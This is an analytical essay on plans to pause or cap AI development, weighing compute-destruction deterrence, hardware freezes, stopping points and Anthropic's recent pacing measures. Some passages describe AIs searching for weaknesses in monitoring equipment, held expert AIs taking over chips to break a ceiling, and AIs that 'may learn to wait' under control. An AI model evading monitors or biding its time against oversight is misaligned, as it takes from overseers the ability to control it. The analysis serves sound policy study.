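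This is a good objection to the most extreme figure. Suppose that a tenth of the year, about five weeks, is taken up by steps that nobody can speed up. The explosion would then take about seven weeks in 2033 and a little over five in 2040. The seven additional years of chips would make little difference, but either explosion would still be much faster than one that takes a year. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that if developers had been a year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be only a month from it in 2033. The two sides therefore agree that the extra compute is dangerous but disagree about how fast the explosion would be.

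### The threat to destroy compute

*AI 2040* proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal fails, so that each country goes back to roughly the compute it had before. It calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence, in which countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Plan A arranges in advance for such sabotage to be easy.

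Under the deal, each country's chips would work only while they kept receiving a code from the other country. In case somebody found a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country would move to seize the other's data centres, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips to prevent their capture. Kokotajlo hopes that this would be much less likely to start a world war than missiles landing near Washington. He is open to hosts other than Mongolia and Canada, and thinks that plenty of countries would want the money and influence.

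Davidson worries that if it takes several days to notice that a country has broken the deal, the explosion may already be over. He also worries that the country may have hidden a copy of its best AI and algorithms, which would give it a head start when everyone rebuilds, or that it could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. He would have developers train AIs everywhere to refuse such work. Kokotajlo would instead have training data centres publish their activity in real time, so that rival companies and independent scientists could spot a problem at once, whereas a visiting inspector might miss it for a month. This helps as long as the published record is accurate, but Davidson worries that a cheating country would tamper with it.

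The second doubt is whether anyone could destroy the data centres quickly enough. A country planning to cheat could disable the codes in secret and send troops to defend the buildings. Banning it from keeping forces nearby would help. A third power would make the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could stop Europe on its own. The United States would have to trust China to do its share, but China and Europe might cheat together.

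Davidson worries most about his third doubt, that nobody would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. Here, fear of retaliation would protect the country that broke the deal. If the United States broke it, China could destroy American data centres only by losing its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the United States would soon rebuild. China would fall further behind after both sides carried out the threat. In 2040 it has a bit more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as many of the older chips that both countries keep in storage, safe from the threat. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and the pressure not to destroy most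 of the economy would be far greater.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous, and wants it to be, because otherwise countries might destroy each other's chips over a trade dispute. In his example of how the threat could fail, a new president favours AI, alignment research has made some real progress, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't sure, but they think it will probably be fine and don't dare to wreck the world economy, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo says this would still be better than today's situation, because everyone would have had several more years to learn, and because governments that were truly frightened would have acted.

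But a government's fear may not match the actual danger. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will wrongly approve a dangerous AI. Foreign governments reading the same reassuring evidence could make the same mistake, and then the threat would fail when it was needed. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan similarly complains that it explains the stalemate over compute in detail but has no real procedure for reaching decisions.

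Davidson suggests that people could let very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if the systems detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also mean trusting AIs with a decision that could wreck the world economy, possibly before researchers had finished aligning them.

### Freezing hardware and letting software advance

To avoid a build-up of compute, Davidson would ban new AI chips and chip factories and let AI improve through software. If the deal failed, companies could start building data centres again, but this would take a long time.

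The biggest downside is for safety, because a fixed supply of chips gives developers more reason to turn to efficient models that reason in neuralese. Davidson calls this a big deal, but argues that somebody will have to align such models eventually unless the world bans them forever. Under Plan A, more capable AIs would help with that work while the stock of chips grew. His alternative would rely on less capable AIs, but people could more easily slow down or stop when something went wrong.

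To keep software from leaking to secret projects, Davidson proposes improving security and favouring algorithms that only work with a lot of compute. Companies could also design their software and chips to work together, so that stolen software would run badly on other chips.

Kokotajlo adds that freezing the supply of chips would leave fewer for useful work and slow the economic growth promised in Plan A. He would still be very happy with this version of the plan.

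Davidson tentatively favours his alternative, mostly because governments could still switch to building data centres later. By then they would know more about whether they could catch cheating quickly and get rid of secret projects.

Davidson has another objection to Plan A, which freezing hardware would partly address. The deal lets China nearly catch up with the United States in compute and gives it all the published algorithms. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed anything, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has now. Davidson fears that this would end with one dictator ruling the world. Even so, he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

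### How much distance is left

If a hold fails, the amount of compute determines how fast a new race would go. The distance left to cover depends on where development stopped, and it is shortest if that was just short of an intelligence explosion.

In *AI 2040*, developers are about a year from superintelligence when the deal begins, and only about two months away once AI has reached the top-expert level. By 2035, when the long hold starts, compute has grown about a thousandfold. By Davidson's arithmetic, that would make an intelligence explosion 125 times as fast, cutting the two months to about half a day. By 2040, it would take a couple of hours. The real times would be longer, since some steps take time however much compute is available, but governments might still have only days or weeks to respond. If they had frozen hardware in 2030, it would still take about two months.

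An early halt leaves developers further from an intelligence explosion if the halt fails. If governments stopped AI development at the end of 2026 and the halt then failed, developers might still need about two years, by Kokotajlo's median estimate, to reach the point where an explosion could begin. That would give governments time to notice the failure and perhaps repair the agreement. They would have less time if chip production had continued or a secret project had made progress during the halt.

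Very little compute builds up during a company's pause. If it grew as fast as in the early years of Plan A, it would only double in five months, which would make an intelligence explosion about 1.6 times as fast. But under Plan C, and in *AI 2027*, the company stops close to superintelligence with competitors right behind it. If one of them overtakes it, the world has at most a few months left before superintelligence, and the company may no longer have any influence over what happens in that time.

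### Minds that may have interests of their own

A hold might also wrong the AIs. Under Plan A, people would keep billions of minds that are as able as top human experts from becoming more capable for years, mainly for human safety and convenience. One critic points out that the scenario's main text covers the economics of this in detail but never discusses whether it is moral.

The imagined hold includes payment for the AIs' work, a right to refuse unpleasant tasks, teams that look after the AIs' welfare, and a practice of storing old models instead of deleting them. The critic replies that people design the system of control first and add these protections afterwards, largely to make the AIs cooperate. The critic doesn't conclude that the hold is wrong, since being intelligent doesn't entitle anyone to power. But AIs ought to be able to earn more trust through good conduct, and those that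 see no way to do so may learn to wait.

Nobody knows whether such AIs would have interests that a hold could harm. If they did, the problem would be far larger under Plan A than in a pause of a few months, because Plan A would hold so many of them for so long. A decades-long early halt would last even longer, but it would hold back systems that are less like human experts. It is easier to doubt that those systems have interests, though an AI might be able to suffer without being especially clever.

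## Whether a project could stop where it meant to

To stop at a chosen level of capability, a project has to notice that its AI has reached that level and act before the AI reaches the next one. This is fairly easy with years between levels but very hard with only weeks.

### How far apart the levels are

In most of the scenarios, AI gets from one level to the next within months. The last column of the table shows how much of that time a project would lose if it took six weeks to notice what it had built and decide to stop.

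| From | To | Time between | Share lost in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman AI researcher | 6 months | About a quarter |
| Superhuman coder (*Takeoff Forecast*) | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 months | About a third |
| Superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*, racing ending) | Superintelligence | 3 months | Almost half |
| Top-expert level (*AI 2040*, without a deal) | Superintelligence | 2 months | About 70% |
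| First halt (*AI 2040*, Plan A) | Top-expert level | About 5 years | About 2% |

On *AI 2040*'s default path, a project that meant to stop at top-expert level would have less than three weeks left before superintelligence. Progress speeds up along the way, so its AI would have covered less than 70% of the distance but would be well past the level the project had chosen. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 works at fifty times the ordinary pace, so it makes almost six years' worth of algorithmic progress in six weeks.

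Six weeks isn't a pessimistic guess. Before the Hugging Face incident, about seven weeks passed between one OpenAI team seeing agents get onto the internet and an alert reaching the company's security team. Judging how capable an AI is can take even longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

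A project could allow for the lag by deciding to stop before its AI reaches the level, but it would then depend on forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which defined most of these levels, was badly surprised by the pace of progress in 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the group's most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the pace it inferred in November.

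A project could also go too far and then return to a weaker model, as OpenBrain does. But switching off the stronger model wouldn't undo its discoveries or anything harmful it had set up in those six weeks.

A project is safer if it slows down long before the level where it means to stop. Under Plan A, AI takes about five years to get from the first halt to the top-expert level, so a regulator who acts six weeks late overshoots that level only slightly. But this only works if governments make the deal before rapid progress begins.

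### Keeping expert-level AI from becoming superintelligence

Plan A also requires AI to stay at the level of top human experts for years after reaching it. One reader of *AI 2040* thought this was impossible. He expected that if millions of AIs worked at that level, superintelligence would follow within a few years, long before 2040.

Under the deal, legal AI research would be closely regulated and open for everyone to see. A secret project would have far less compute, and it would struggle to use the legally available expert AIs for its research because governments would monitor how people used them. The team's best guess was that a secret project had about a 10% chance of reaching the top-expert level undetected before 2040, and that the deal had about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

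This answers the original objection well. Expert AIs don't become superintelligent just by working for a long time, since somebody has to use compute to train a successor, and a verified ceiling forbids that. By the paper's estimates, politics is a much bigger threat to the ceiling than secret research.

The reader replied that people would lose control of so many brilliant agents however strict the regulation was. This is a separate objection about containing the AIs, and a rule for human companies doesn't answer it. The AIs could break the rule themselves if they took over enough chips.

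Knowledge would also build up despite the ceiling. Top-expert AIs doing alignment research would learn a lot about how AI works, and some of it would help make AI more capable. Governments could prevent anyone from using this knowledge in a large training run while the deal lasted. If the deal failed, the next step might take less than two months even without extra chips.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

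Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies. AI can do this without being a superhuman coder. A company may still need its engineers to decide what to build and to check the results, so its AI could fail the AI Futures Project's test for an automated coder.

How much AI speeds up research is a better guide. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

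The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

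1. If AI speeds up only algorithms and not the growth in compute, algorithms have to improve about 2–3 times as fast to double progress overall.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally to finding better algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or about 4–9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

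Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Greenblatt expected a superhuman coder to speed up research labour about 15 times, so AI appears to be getting close to that level, though self-reports are easy to inflate.

Lifland and his colleagues estimate that AI currently makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they consider five months ahead of *AI 2027*. By a simpler comparison, AI is roughly on schedule and near the stage just before the superhuman coder. If algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, 1.7x overall means a progress multiplier of about 2.4x for algorithms. The scenario gives Agent-2 a multiplier of 3x in January 2027.

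*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason before they answer. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, so perhaps it got the same one-off benefit a year later. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the speedup now. Its reasons for the latter view are redacted, so outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement.

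The sceptical explanation might change the dates less than expected. Even if progress stays at its recent pace, one of Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Their other simple methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

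### Which stopping points AI has passed

Some of the earliest places to stop are already behind us.

| Stopping point | Has AI passed it? |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ training operations (limit on new models in the MIRI draft) | Yes, before the draft appeared |
| High autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system (Aguirre) | Arguably |
| AI speeds up research labour threefold (early pause under Plan C) | Probably |
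| A year before automated AI research (first halt under Plan A) | Probably, or very soon |
| Superhuman coder | Close, but unclear |
| Minimum-handoff level (Plan C) | Probably not |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No |
| Top-expert level | No |

AI development could still halt before AI research is automated. Amodei writes that AI can't yet build its own successors without people, though it may be able to in the near future (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). But Scher and his colleagues wanted to stop well before that point, and most of that margin is gone.

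The change is most awkward for Plan A, whose first halt was meant to come about a year before AI research is fully automated. If such automation arrives in 2027, the halt was due some time in 2026, not in 2029 as in the scenario.

A different problem with Plan C is that a company might not recognise the minimum-handoff level. Cotra's estimate of 10 times is already within Larsen's range of 5 to 100 times for AIs at that level, if his range refers to research labour. AI's weakness in conceptual safety research is a good reason to think the level is still some way off, but a company couldn't tell that from the speed of research alone.

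### A ceiling that companies could measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

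Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) describes Pachocki's idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company would adopt a series of limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. This is much like Kokotajlo's suggestion that developers halt several times on the way to superintelligence, except that in Pachocki's version each company would hold itself to the limits.

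OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a company that took six weeks to react to reaching a limit would overshoot it by about as much as it would have in ten months at the old rate.

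The acceleration may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use the chips it had been accumulating. That would explain the timing of the acceleration even if AI did not contribute to it. This account is plausible but not very comforting for anyone setting a limit, because it means progress can build up unseen and then arrive within months.

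Loss also misses many gains in capability because it depends only on pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI developed reasoning models in between. A limit slightly above both losses would have stopped both models, and one slightly below both would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

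Companies also use different data and divide text into units differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is the main difficulty with using loss to stop at a particular level. Companies can measure loss precisely, but they don't know what value corresponds to a superhuman coder or an AI that could take over safety research, so they would also have to test what the finished models can do.

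### What companies have committed to

Anthropic has a threshold of its own for automated research. By Cotra's account of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI progress meets it when two things are true:

- Progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic expects it to be.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing AI research, and not to something else such as faster growth in compute.

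Under *AI 2027*'s assumptions, overall progress doubles at a multiplier of about 3x, which is what Agent-2 provides. Anthropic's threshold therefore comes well before OpenBrain slows down, and probably before a superhuman coder exists.

It is less clear when AI reaches the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range of 1.1x to 2.9x extends well above and below it, so honest people could easily disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

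Crossing a threshold can serve as a warning, but it also doesn't make a company stop. Anthropic pledged to pause if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. In the scenarios, every stopping point is tied to an event, such as a treaty taking effect or a company using up its lead.

In July, AI company employees signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei as well as co-founders and chief scientists of AI companies, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Another signatory, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, Axios reports.

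Critics accused the companies of seeking rules that would favour them, of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last criticism is partly fair, because a company can slow down alone. But as *AI 2027* and Plan C both show, it can't do so for long without losing its lead.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. The statement calls for the means to do this and leaves the choice of level for later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's temporary changes of pace that summer were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

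By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland disagrees and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international deal.

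### Six weeks or three days

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

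Lifland modelled the effect and found that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

The two figures differ because Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks but didn't stop its research. Its researchers can keep looking for better algorithms with the models they already have, and the run can use whatever they have found when it starts in January. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, Anthropic would lose about two and a half days of progress by going without it for 42 days.

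If this is right, Anthropic also loses very little of its research lead through the delay, though it may lose sales by releasing the model later. A company can't give up six weeks of its lead and postpone dangerous AI by only three days, unless its competitors would build it first. So either the estimated delay is too short or "very substantial" is too strong.

Anthropic may deserve more credit than the three days suggest. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would slow capability research in a way that delaying one run doesn't. Six more weeks of security work are also useful even if dangerous AI arrives at almost the same time.

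Amodei proposes a stronger measure for future laws, which would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested similar rules with the AI Futures Project's model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to top-expert level (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
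|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he expects to delay the top-expert level by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The delays to the top-expert level and to superintelligence are longer than the wait because the rule applies to every new model, whereas Anthropic's six weeks apply once. The delays are still fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

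Amodei had hoped pacing might gain "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would gain about four months and still let AI pass through every level. A company or government can hold AI at one level only by limiting the research itself. Lifland therefore prefers to cap the compute companies can use for AI research, and would like them to pause that research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a deal.
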